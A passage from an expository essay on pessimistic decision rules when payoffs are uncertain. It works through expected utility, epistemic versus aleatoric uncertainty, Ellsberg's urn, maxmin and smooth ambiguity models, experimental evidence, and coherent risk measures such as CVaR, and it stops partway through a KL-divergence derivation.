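# Risk aversion when the payoffs are unknown: pessimistic decision rules and ensembles of models

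## Unknown payoffs and the two kinds of uncertainty

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its options will bring. Often the agent does not know the payoffs, the numbers that measure how good each outcome would be. A patient considering an operation may know the surgeon's success rate but have very little idea what life afterwards would be worth. A program that infers its goal from watching people may find several goals that fit their behavior equally well. Textbook problems usually leave out this uncertainty by assuming that the agent knows the payoffs and is only unsure which outcome it will get.

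One way to be careful when payoffs are unknown is to score each option by an unfavourable but still plausible estimate of its payoff, then choose the option with the best score. Pessimistic rules like this are used in economics, statistics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward (the field's word for payoff). They depart from a standard theory in which uncertainty about payoffs often doesn't, on its own, call for caution.

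### Expected utility and risk aversion

The standard theory tells an agent to maximise expected utility. Write u(x) for the utility of an outcome x, a number for how much the agent wants it. If an option L leads to outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, then

EU(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

and the agent should take the option for which this sum is highest. The probabilities can be public ones, as with a lottery, or they can be the agent's own degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has the example of a cook who wonders whether the next egg for the omelette is rotten. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a short list of consistency conditions behaves as if maximising such a sum, and Savage did the same for subjective probabilities in 1954.

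An agent is risk-averse if it values a gamble below its average payoff. This happens when its utility function u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before. For example, suppose u(x) = √x and a fair coin toss pays 0 or 8. The average payoff is 4, but the expected utility is half of √8, or √2, which is the utility of a sure 2. The agent would therefore accept a sure 2 in place of the toss. An agent whose u is a straight line values a gamble at its average payoff and is risk-neutral.

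The theory also implies that only the final probability of each outcome counts, not how it came about. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, lists this as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, and remarks that people often forget it. A prize of £5,000 for tossing three heads in a row must be worth the same as one for drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of eight, because each has a one in eight chance.

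### Models, posteriors and two ways of being unsure

A model, in what follows, is a complete account of what each option leads to and what it pays. An agent that doesn't know the true account can keep several models and give each a probability. It starts with a prior probability for every model h. When evidence D arrives, it multiplies each prior by the probability of that evidence under the model, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

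p(h | D) ∝ p(h) · p(D | h)

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) write in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the posterior over models captures the learner's state of knowledge, and that the more it concentrates on a few similar models, the less ignorant the learner is.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains even when the agent knows the true model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin, but they could resolve their uncertainty about the word with a dictionary, and there is no similar way to look up how the coin will land.

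### Three options under five models

Suppose an agent has five models, all equally likely on its evidence, and must choose among three options. SAFE pays 2 whichever model is true. COIN pays 0 or 8 on the toss of a fair coin, whichever model is true. NOVEL pays 9 under three of the models, 8 under the fourth, and −10 under the fifth, with no chance involved once the model is known.

The law of total variance splits the spread of an option's payoff Y into two parts, where M is the model:

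Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M)] + Var(E[Y | M])

The term E[Var(Y | M)], the average variance within a model, is the aleatoric part. The term Var(E[Y | M]), the variance of the models' mean payoffs, is the epistemic part. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) uses this split for neural networks, where M is the network's weights, drawn from their posterior.

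For COIN, every model has a mean of 4 and payoffs that lie 4 away from it, so the variance within models is 16 and the variance between them is 0. For NOVEL, the five payoffs differ from their mean of 5 by 4, 4, 4, 3 and −15. The squares of those sum to 282, and a fifth of that is 56.4. (One model accounts for 225 of the 282.)

| Option | Payoff | Mean | Variance within models | Variance between models |
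|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 2 under all five | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| COIN | 0 or 8 by a fair coin, under all five | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| NOVEL | 9, 9, 9, 8 or −10, depending on the model | 5 | 0 | 56.4 |

Evidence can change only the between-model column. If the agent finds a clue that is half as likely under the −10 model as under the other four, the probability of that model drops from 1/5 to 1/9. NOVEL's mean then rises to about 6.7, and its variance falls to about 34.9. COIN's mean and variance do not change.

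A risk-neutral agent compares means and chooses NOVEL. A second agent is averse only to its own ignorance. It calculates each option's mean under each model, then averages those means over the worst half of the models, so chance within a model doesn't lower an option's score. A third agent dislikes bad results whatever their source, so it averages over the worst half of all outcomes.

| Option | Mean over everything | Mean over worst half of models | Mean over worst half of outcomes |
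|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| COIN | 4 | **4** | 0 |
| NOVEL | **5** | 1 | 1 |

So the agent averse only to ignorance takes COIN, and the agent averse to all bad outcomes takes SAFE. But choosing COIN doesn't by itself show an aversion to ignorance. An agent that subtracts a small multiple of the total variance, whatever its source, also chooses COIN when the multiple is between roughly 0.025 and 0.125. A better test replaces NOVEL with a wheel of five equal sectors, marked 9, 9, 9, 8 and −10, with known odds. The agent averse only to ignorance switches to the wheel, because its mean is 5 under every model. The agent averse to all bad outcomes still scores the wheel at 1 and stays with SAFE. Expected utility theory doesn't permit the switch, because each payoff has the same final probability on the wheel as under NOVEL. Economists call the preference behind the switch ambiguity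 aversion.

Even someone with no special dislike of ignorance has a practical reason to keep the two columns apart. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, writing for engineers who assess the reliability of structures, point out that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose the agent must commit in advance to ten rounds of the same option, with a fresh toss each round. With COIN, good and bad tosses tend to cancel, and the chance of ending with nothing is 1 in 1,024. With NOVEL, the same model is true in every round, so nothing cancels and the chance of a total of −100 is still one in five.

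Some researchers who separate the two kinds of uncertainty don't want to penalise the epistemic kind. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that marks options down for chance but treats ignorance as a reason to explore. It was tested in a small grid where a route along a cliff edge returned 4.8 on average, with a 5% chance of a gust knocking the agent off, and a detour returned exactly 4. Versions with the penalty for chance learned to take the detour, while the version without it kept to the edge. A version whose estimate of chance also picked up some ignorance took longer to find the detour and fell more often in the meantime, which is decent evidence that mixing up the two is harmful. In the running example, the same penalty (half a standard deviation) would lower COIN to 2 and leave NOVEL at 5.

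### Why an unknown payoff does not by itself make an agent careful

NOVEL's variance of 56.4 should not matter to a risk-neutral agent that has to choose once. The agent averages 9, 9, 9, 8 and −10 to get 5, then behaves exactly as it would if NOVEL were certain to pay 5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in prediction. A learner who knows a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does a learner who considers every possible bias equally likely and averages over them.

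The result extends from single choices to long sequences of actions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that watches an expert act and forms a posterior over the reward functions the expert might be pursuing. The learner then needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each state of the world. A policy, together with the known workings of the environment, determines how often the agent will visit each state on average, with later visits counting for less. Call that list of visit counts w, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The value of the policy is the sum of visits times rewards, w · R. Since w does not depend on which reward function is true,

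E[w · R] = w · E[R]

The left side is what the policy earns on average over the posterior, and the right side is what it would earn if the reward were known to equal the posterior mean. The two are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both, and the learner needs only the mean of its posterior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equality in a method that trains a network to predict rewards directly from human behaviour.

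An agent that considers a range of possible rewards but maximises expected reward will enter NOVEL as confidently as an agent with no doubts. Any case for pessimism has to overcome this obstacle.

The equality depends on three conditions. The agent's utility must be linear in reward, since for a concave u the average of u(R) is lower than u of the average. The environment's transition probabilities must be known, because over many steps a policy's value is not a linear function of them. And the agent must learn nothing useful about the reward before it acts. If it could find out which model is true before choosing, it would take NOVEL in four cases out of five and COIN in the other, for an average of (9 + 9 + 9 + 8 + 4)/5 = 7.8. Finding out first is therefore worth up to 2.8, even to a risk-neutral agent.

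*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) works this out for an agent that has a fixed probability of learning the true reward at each step. Until it learns the reward, it cannot do better than maximise the mean reward. Over the whole problem, though, the best policy balances mean reward against the ability to do well later under many different rewards. This can look a lot like caution, because the agent has a reason to avoid breaking things it may turn out to need. That reason disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn or no time left to use what it learns.

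### Does the distinction hold up?

A fair number of people think the split between 16 and 56.4 is less solid than it looks. The oldest objection is that what counts as chance depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin as its example. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the landing better than chance, so uncertainty that had been aleatoric would become epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about scientific modelling in general, where a richer model can capture as structure what a simpler one treats as noise.

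This can change decisions. Suppose we split each of the five models into two, one in which the coin will land heads and one in which it will land tails. Nothing in the world has changed, but COIN's variance now lies between models and COIN's mean over the worst half of the ten models is 0, so the agent averse only to ignorance switches from COIN to SAFE. The other two agents make the same choices as before.

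The usual reply is pragmatic. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. By that test, the ten-model version serves no purpose unless the agent has some way to find out how the coin will land. If it does, the new description is better, and COIN really has become a matter of ignorance. The split is therefore well defined once someone has settled which models to consider and what the agent could learn. This seems right, but the behaviour of an agent that penalises only ignorance still depends on a modelling decision.

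Machine learning researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, and they commonly measure it as mutual information, which is how much knowing the true model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure cannot both be right. Suppose there is a hidden fair bit and two places to collect data. In the first place the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and in the second the label equals the bit. All the training data come from the first place, and the task is to predict a label in the second. By the standard measure the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet no amount of further training data reduces it, while a single observation from the second place removes it completely.

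The running example has the same structure. All five models agree about SAFE and COIN, so an agent can't learn which model is true by playing those two, however many rounds it plays. One round of NOVEL would show whether the −10 model is true. An agent too cautious to play NOVEL therefore never collects the data that could show its caution was unnecessary.

Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty according to whether more data of the same kind would reduce it or only data from somewhere else. In a noisy version of the construction, where labels in the informative place are wrong 10% of the time, ten observations from there reduce the epistemic term from 0.368 to below 0.007, while no amount of ordinary training data reduces it at all. Young also considers the objection that nobody holds the crude definition, and that people only ever meant "reducible by some data or other". Young replies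 that anyone who says this has already conceded the point, and that working systems still act on the crude definition when they respond to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more of the same data.

Other critics doubt that "epistemic" has a single meaning. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its candidates down to two models, each certain of the opposite answer. This learner's epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement among the remaining models, but almost zero if it means the number of models remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the two terms have too many meanings and proposes starting from the decision instead. On this account, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss the decision-maker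 cares about, the learning method, and how new data will arrive. The choice of loss matters even in the small example, because squared error leads to variance as the measure of uncertainty, while a common way of scoring probabilistic forecasts leads to entropy. Entropy doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, so NOVEL's entropy would be the same if its −10 were a −10,000.

None of this undermines the table of variances, since its models and measure are explicit, but the list of models has a more worrying gap. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category to the usual two, ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. In the example, that is the possibility that all five models are wrong and NOVEL pays −1,000. The posterior gives this possibility no probability, so it appears in neither column of variance,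 and an agent that relies on the worst of its five models will still put NOVEL's worst case at −10.

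## Decision rules for unknown probabilities

An agent that avoids NOVEL but accepts a wheel with the same payoffs at known odds breaks a rule of expected utility theory. Many people make choices like this, and the usual demonstration is an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor doesn't know. Before one ball is drawn, the bettor chooses between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

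| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No set of probabilities fits both choices. If $100 has a utility of 1, $0 has a utility of 0, and R, B and Y are the probabilities of the three colours, then the expected utilities are R for bet I, B for II, R + Y for III and B + Y for IV. Preferring I to II means R > B, but preferring IV to III means B + Y > R + Y, which simplifies to B > R. A different utility for money wouldn't remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two prizes.

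The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share in some event should not affect which one the agent prefers. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that shared payoff to $100 turns them into bets III and IV, and people's preference reverses.

People choose bets I and IV, and the reason they give is that they know the odds. Bet I wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, while the probability for bet II is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. Bet IV wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, while the probability for bet III is somewhere between 1/3 and 1.

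Ellsberg collected these answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", many of them from decision theorists. Samuelson and Debreu followed the axioms, but Savage, who had written them, violated them and on reflection wanted to stand by his choice. Ellsberg got the same result with two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mix of the two colours. Most people preferred to draw from the known urn whether they were betting on red or on black, as if each colour in the unknown urn had a chance below one half.

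### Rules that use no probabilities

Statisticians and economists already had several rules for choosing without probabilities. Each rule starts from a list of states, each of which determines the payoff of every option. In the running example, a state specifies which of the five models is true and how the coin lands.

Wald's maximin rule scores an option a by its lowest payoff in any state s:

choose a to maximise minₛ u(a, s)

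SAFE's lowest payoff is 2, COIN's is 0 and NOVEL's is −10, so the agent takes SAFE. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) quotes Wald's 1950 argument that the rule seems reasonable when a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. That argument fits COIN poorly, because the agent knows the coin's odds but the rule doesn't use them.

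Hurwicz's rule mixes the worst payoff with the best, using a weight α between 0 and 1 for the agent's pessimism:

score(a) = α · minₛ u(a, s) + (1 − α) · maxₛ u(a, s)

SAFE always scores 2, COIN scores 8 − 8α and NOVEL scores 9 − 19α. The agent chooses NOVEL if α is below 1/11, COIN if α is between 1/11 and 3/4, and SAFE if α is above 3/4. Payoffs between the two extremes have no effect. NOVEL would score the same if it paid −10 under four of the models and 9 under only one.

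Savage proposed judging options by regret, which is the best payoff available in a state minus the chosen option's payoff in that state. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| State | Regret of SAFE | Regret of COIN | Regret of NOVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVEL pays 9, coin pays 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| NOVEL pays 9, coin pays 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| NOVEL pays 8, coin pays 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
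| NOVEL pays 8, coin pays 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| NOVEL pays −10, coin pays 8 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| NOVEL pays −10, coin pays 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Largest regret | **7** | 9 | 18 |

The agent takes SAFE again, but for a different reason. SAFE's largest regret comes from missing NOVEL's 9, and COIN's is larger. Now suppose NOVEL is no longer on offer. SAFE's largest regret becomes 6 (the coin would have paid 8), COIN's becomes 2, and the agent switches to COIN. Withdrawing an option that the agent would have rejected anyway has reversed its ranking of the other two. Ellsberg notes in a footnote that a regret minimiser can never violate the sure-thing principle, because shared payoffs turn into regrets of zero, but that its choices don't come from a single consistent ranking of options.

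None of these rules explains the choices at the urn. All four bets have a minimum of $0 and a maximum of $100, so an agent following maximin or Hurwicz's rule would be indifferent between the bets in each pair. The largest regret is also the same for every bet. Ellsberg argues that these rules suit complete ignorance, but the person at the urn knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

### The worst of several priors

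Ellsberg's own rule keeps that knowledge. The person has a best estimate of the probabilities, plus a set of other distributions that their information doesn't let them rule out. Each option then gets the score

ρ · (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected payoff over the set)

where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. Take a prize worth 6, a best estimate of one third for each colour, and ρ = 1/4. Bet I scores 2 and bet II scores 0.5, while III scores 2.5 and IV scores 4, which gives the usual choices. As ρ rises to 3/4, bet II climbs to 1.5 and III to 3.5, so the preference weakens as confidence grows.

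With the same numbers, nobody could recover this person's probabilities from their bets, because they act as if black had a probability of 1/12 when they bet on it and 7/12 when they bet against it by choosing red or yellow. Ellsberg calls this conservatism rather than true pessimism, because the person doesn't expect the worst.

The rule also implies that people will give up some expected payoff to get known odds, up to a point. Ellsberg found that many people still preferred the known urn when its winning colour had only 49 balls in 100, though they switched once the odds got bad enough. In the running example, NOVEL has a best estimate of 5 and a worst case of −10, so it scores 15ρ − 10. That beats COIN's 4 only if the confidence ρ is above 14/15, or about 93%.

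Gilboa and Schmeidler turned the worst-case part into a complete theory, which they published in a journal in 1989. The agent has a set C of priors and values an option f at its lowest expected utility over the set:

V(f) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)]

The rule reduces to expected utility if C contains a single prior, and to Wald's maximin if C contains every distribution over states. For the three-colour urn, C is naturally the set of distributions with R = 1/3 and B anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The four bets are then worth 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the agent makes the usual choices.

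In the running example, suppose the agent accepts that the coin is fair but has no idea how likely each of the five models is. COIN is worth 4 under every prior. NOVEL's worst prior puts all the probability on the −10 model, so NOVEL is worth −10 and the agent chooses COIN, whereas maximin over states chose SAFE. The agent would choose NOVEL under some narrower sets of priors. If the other four models are equally likely and the −10 model has probability q, NOVEL's expected payoff is 8.75 − 18.75q. This is above COIN's 4 as long as no prior in the set has q higher than about 0.253.

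Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from conditions on preferences. They assume the agent can mix two options using a device with known odds, such as a fair coin. Expected utility requires the independence axiom: if the agent prefers f to g, it must prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for every h. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace this axiom with two weaker conditions.

- Certainty-independence: the requirement holds only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same thing in every state.
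- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either.

The reason for the change is hedging. In the three-colour urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in the worst case. But black and yellow balls together make up 2/3 of the urn, so a person who tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two colours to back wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore better than either bet alone, which full independence rules out. Mixing in a constant h provides no hedge, so the agent has no reason to change its ranking.

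The remaining conditions are standard. The agent ranks all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies all the conditions exactly when its choices follow the formula above for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

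### The smooth ambiguity model

The set of priors is hard to interpret because it reflects both an agent's information and its caution. Suppose one agent's set lets q range from 0.15 to 0.25 and another's lets it range from 0.1 to 0.3. The first takes NOVEL and the second takes COIN. The second agent may have worse information, or it may have the same information and be more cautious, and we can't tell which from the theory. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji make this criticism in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002; journal version 2005). Their example is an economist who wants to know how a contract should change if the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity than the employer. With sets of priors, it's unclear how to change the worker's attitude without also changing the worker's information.

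Their own model has separate parts for belief and attitude. The agent gives each model m a probability μ(m), works out the option's expected utility under each model, and averages a function φ of those expected utilities:

V(f) = Σₘ μ(m) · φ( E[u(f) | m] )

The curvature of u describes the agent's attitude to chance, as in ordinary expected utility, while the curvature of φ describes its attitude to not knowing which model is true. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to expected utility with the averaged probabilities, and uncertainty about the model carries no penalty. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes spread in expected utility between models, for the same mathematical reason that an agent with a concave u dislikes spread in payoffs.

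Take u(x) = x and φ(x) = −exp(−x/τ), where a smaller τ means a more sharply curved φ. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, apart from the straight line, exponential functions are the only ones for which adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of every option never changes a ranking. With this φ, the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as f is

−τ log Σₘ μ(m) · exp(−E[f | m] / τ)

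Finance uses the same formula as a risk measure. SAFE is worth 2 and COIN is worth 4 at every τ, since neither value varies from model to model. NOVEL's value depends heavily on τ.

| τ | Value of NOVEL | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| no curvature | 5 | NOVEL |
| 100 | 4.71 | NOVEL |
| 50 | 4.39 | NOVEL |
| 20 | 3.34 | COIN |
| 10 | 1.31 | COIN |
| 5 | −2.40 | COIN |
| 1 | −8.39 | COIN |
| limit as τ approaches 0 | −10 | COIN |

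The choice changes at a τ of about 31.5. The bottom row is the maxmin value over the five models, which is the worst model's expected payoff, w. If that model has probability p, the sum inside the logarithm is at least p · exp(−w/τ) and at most exp(−w/τ). The agent's valuation therefore lies between w and w + τ log(1/p), and it approaches w as τ shrinks. Klibanoff and colleagues prove the result for any sequence of φ's whose curvature grows without limit. If one option has a higher worst-case expected utility than another, an agent far enough along the sequence prefers it.

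Away from the limit, an option's value still depends on the probability of the worst model, which is probably the main practical advantage over maxmin. Suppose evidence lowers the probability of the −10 model from one in five to one in a million. At τ = 1, the value of NOVEL rises from −8.39 to about 3.8, while its maxmin value over the five models stays at −10.

Moving the same exponential curve from φ to u shows how the model separates the two attitudes. An agent with a straight u and an exponential φ with τ = 2 values COIN at 4, NOVEL at −6.78, and the wheel, which has NOVEL's payoffs at known odds, at 5, so it would take the wheel. An agent with a straight φ and the exponential curve in u values COIN at only 1.35 and both NOVEL and the wheel at −6.78, so it stays with SAFE.

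Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ by comparing two kinds of bet. Some bets have known odds, and the agent's choices among them reveal u. Others pay according to which model is true, and the agent's choices among those reveal a second utility function, v. The function φ converts u into v, so it is concave when the agent is more cautious about bets on models than about bets with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who gets different forecasts from several experts and guesses that a particular expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed. The manager may well trust that 20% less than the 20% printed on a lottery ticket.

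The weak point is that bets on which model is true can be impossible to settle. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that the bets can be on any checkable event tied to a model, such as one expert proving better informed than the rest. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid the problem by deriving the formula from choices among ordinary options. They study the case where the agent believes that data could in principle reveal the true probabilities.

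### What people do in experiments

If people really do separate ignorance from chance, they should be indifferent between a simple lottery and a two-stage lottery with the same overall odds, and averse only to unknown odds. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns of ten balls each:

- Urn 1 held five red and five black balls.
- Urn 2 held an unknown mix.
- Urn 3 held a number of red balls set by drawing a ticket numbered 0 to 10.
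- Urn 4 held either ten red or ten black balls, with equal chances.

Subjects picked a colour for each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A random offer decided whether they sold the bet or played it, a procedure meant to make naming their true lowest price the best strategy. Subjects who believed the experimenter had stacked an urn against one colour could pick the other, so this belief gave them no reason to price the bet lower. Bets on urns 1, 3 and 4 all win with a probability of one half.

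With a $2 prize, 104 subjects asked an average of $1.06, $0.88, $0.93 and $0.95 for the four urns, in order. With a $20 prize, another 38 subjects asked $8.37, $6.66, $7.25 and $7.74. Both groups asked the least for the unknown urn, but they also asked less for the two-stage urns than for the first urn, even though they knew the exact odds of the two-stage urns.

Of the 142 subjects, 23 priced the three known-odds urns identically, and 22 of those gave the unknown urn the same price as urn 1. Only 6 of the other 119 priced the unknown urn the same as urn 1. This association is partly due to 17 people who priced every urn at exactly half the prize, but it remains when they are excluded.

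This counts against maxmin expected utility as a description of how people choose. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an ambiguity-averse person should price urn 2 below the other three urns and price those three equally, but only one subject did. The smooth model has the same problem if φ applies only to ignorance, though Halevy notes that it can fit many subjects if φ also applies to the first stage of a lottery with known odds. Applying φ this way gives up the clean separation between ignorance and chance.

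Halevy also describes an explanation, developed with Feltkamp, in which people carry over a habit from situations where the same unknown affects them repeatedly, so that good and bad outcomes don't cancel out, as in ten rounds of NOVEL. If each urn paid on two draws, with the ball replaced in between, urn 1 would pay nothing a quarter of the time and urn 4 half the time. Urn 1 has no such advantage with a single draw, but people might still prefer it out of habit.

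Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found a weaker link in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*. They used urns of two balls and a prize of €50. A participant filled the unknown urn by publicly drawing two covered balls from a bag of twelve, so not even the experimenter knew the colours. Of the 115 subjects, 75 were students at an elite French engineering school.

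| | Halevy | Abdellaoui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 142 | 115 |
| Valued all known-odds urns alike | 23 | 17 |
| Valued the unknown urn like the simple known one | 28 | 30 |
| Did both | 22 | 13 |

Of the 30 subjects who were neutral about ambiguity, 17 still treated two-stage lotteries differently from simple ones, compared with 6 of 28 in Halevy's data. Another 17 subjects treated all known odds alike, but four of them were averse to the unknown urn, compared with 1 of 23 in Halevy's data. All four were engineers, which suggests that ambiguity aversion isn't just a failure to multiply probabilities. But four people is a small sample, and the difference from Halevy's result is only marginally significant. The evidence that neutral subjects often mishandle two-stage lotteries is stronger.

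Some of the disagreement may come from how the experiments worked. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers and found that most of them combined known probabilities correctly when the sums were simple. Their attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to their attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when one of the stages was itself a matter of judgement. The method of payment also matters. In *Reduction of compound lotteries with objective probabilities*, subjects treated two-stage lotteries differently from simple ones when the experimenters paid out on one of 40 choices, but showed no sign of doing so when they had only one choice to make. This problem applies more directly to the study by Abdellaoui and colleagues, who also paid on one randomly selected choice, than to Halevy's, which paid on all four urns.

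A minority of the people Ellsberg questioned preferred the ambiguous bets, choosing II over I and III over IV, which breaks the sure-thing principle in the opposite direction. Ellsberg suggests that they gave weight to the best plausible odds instead of the worst. In Halevy's $2 experiment, seven subjects classed as optimists asked for an average of $1.17 for the unknown urn and $0.89 for the known one. Halevy also cites Fox and Tversky's finding that prices for known and unknown urns didn't differ significantly when people priced them without comparing them. Some ambiguity aversion may therefore depend on comparing a bet with a better-understood one.

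The chance of winning may matter as well. In a separate experiment with 94 subjects, Abdellaoui and colleagues measured how much less people would accept for a two-stage lottery than for a simple one with the same odds. The average discount was €0.36 when the chance of winning was 1/12, €1.20 when it was 1/2, and €2.23 when it was 11/12. Other experimenters have found the same upward trend for unknown odds, and in some earlier studies people valued two-stage lotteries with a low chance of winning above the equivalent simple ones. Neither a φ that is concave everywhere nor a rule that always uses the worst prior can produce that preference.

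## How a worst-case rule reproduces risk aversion

Rules for unknown odds have close relatives in finance, where a common problem is how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have. They measured risk as the cash needed to make a position acceptable, so a higher number was worse. If we reverse the sign, the measure becomes a value V(X) for an uncertain payoff X, and the properties are:

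- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every state, then V(X) is at least V(Y).
- Translation: adding a sure amount c to X raises its value by c.
- Homogeneity: multiplying every payoff by the same positive number multiplies the value by that number.
- Superadditivity: V(X + Y) is at least V(X) + V(Y), so holding two positions together never adds risk.

Artzner and colleagues call a measure with all four properties coherent. The properties don't mention a worst case, but together they imply one. A measure is coherent exactly when there is a set C of probability distributions such that

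V(X) = min over Q in C of E_Q[X]

This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin formula, with payoffs in place of utilities.

The proof is short when the number of states is finite. Call a position acceptable if its value is at least zero. By homogeneity and superadditivity, sums and positive multiples of acceptable positions are also acceptable, so these positions form a convex cone. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space contains the positions for which a particular weighted sum of payoffs is at least zero. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, so dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. A position is therefore acceptable exactly when its expected payoff is at least zero under every distribution in some set. By the translation property, V(X) is the largest sure amount the agent could give up and still hold an acceptable position.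 This amount is the lowest of the expected payoffs of X under those distributions.

### CVaR as a worst case

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the standard example of a coherent measure. At level α it is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of cases. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, give its set of distributions. If P is the agent's own distribution, C contains every Q that satisfies

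Q(s) ≤ P(s)/α for every state s

An imaginary adversary may therefore multiply the probability of any state by up to 1/α, as long as the total is still one.

The averages over the worst half of the models in the running example were CVaRs with α = 1/2. At this α, the adversary can raise the probability of each model from 1/5 to at most 2/5. Against NOVEL it puts 2/5 on the −10 model, 2/5 on the model that pays 8, and the remaining 1/5 on the models that pay 9. The expected payoff is then −4 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 1, as before. At α = 1 the adversary can't change the probabilities, and NOVEL is worth its mean of 5. At α = 1/5 or below, the adversary can put all the probability on the −10 model. NOVEL beats COIN's 4 only if α is above 0.8, so even an agent that leaves out only the best quarter of the models chooses COIN.

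COIN shows how the same mathematics describes risk aversion. Suppose an agent is certain that the coin is fair and values COIN by its average over the worst half of tosses, which is 0. A risk-neutral agent that plans for the worst possible bias of the coin also values COIN at 0. The two agents would make the same choices among bets on this coin, although the first dislikes known risks and the second distrusts its probabilities.

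Homogeneity is the most disputed of the four properties. Föllmer and Weber object that it makes an acceptable position acceptable at any size, however large. Without it, the adversary may choose any distribution but has to pay a charge that depends on the distribution:

V(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + charge(Q) }

A coherent measure is the special case where the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it. The wider class also has an axiomatic basis. Föllmer and Weber report that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini derived the formula with a penalty by weakening Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom.

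### An adversary that pays to change the odds

One choice of charge leads back to the exponential formula of the smooth ambiguity model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from P:

D(Q‖P) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If five models start out equally likely, shifting all the probability to one of them gives a divergence of log 5, or about 1.61.

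Suppose the adversary pays τ times this divergence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out what it will do. It chooses Q to minimise

Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ + τ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

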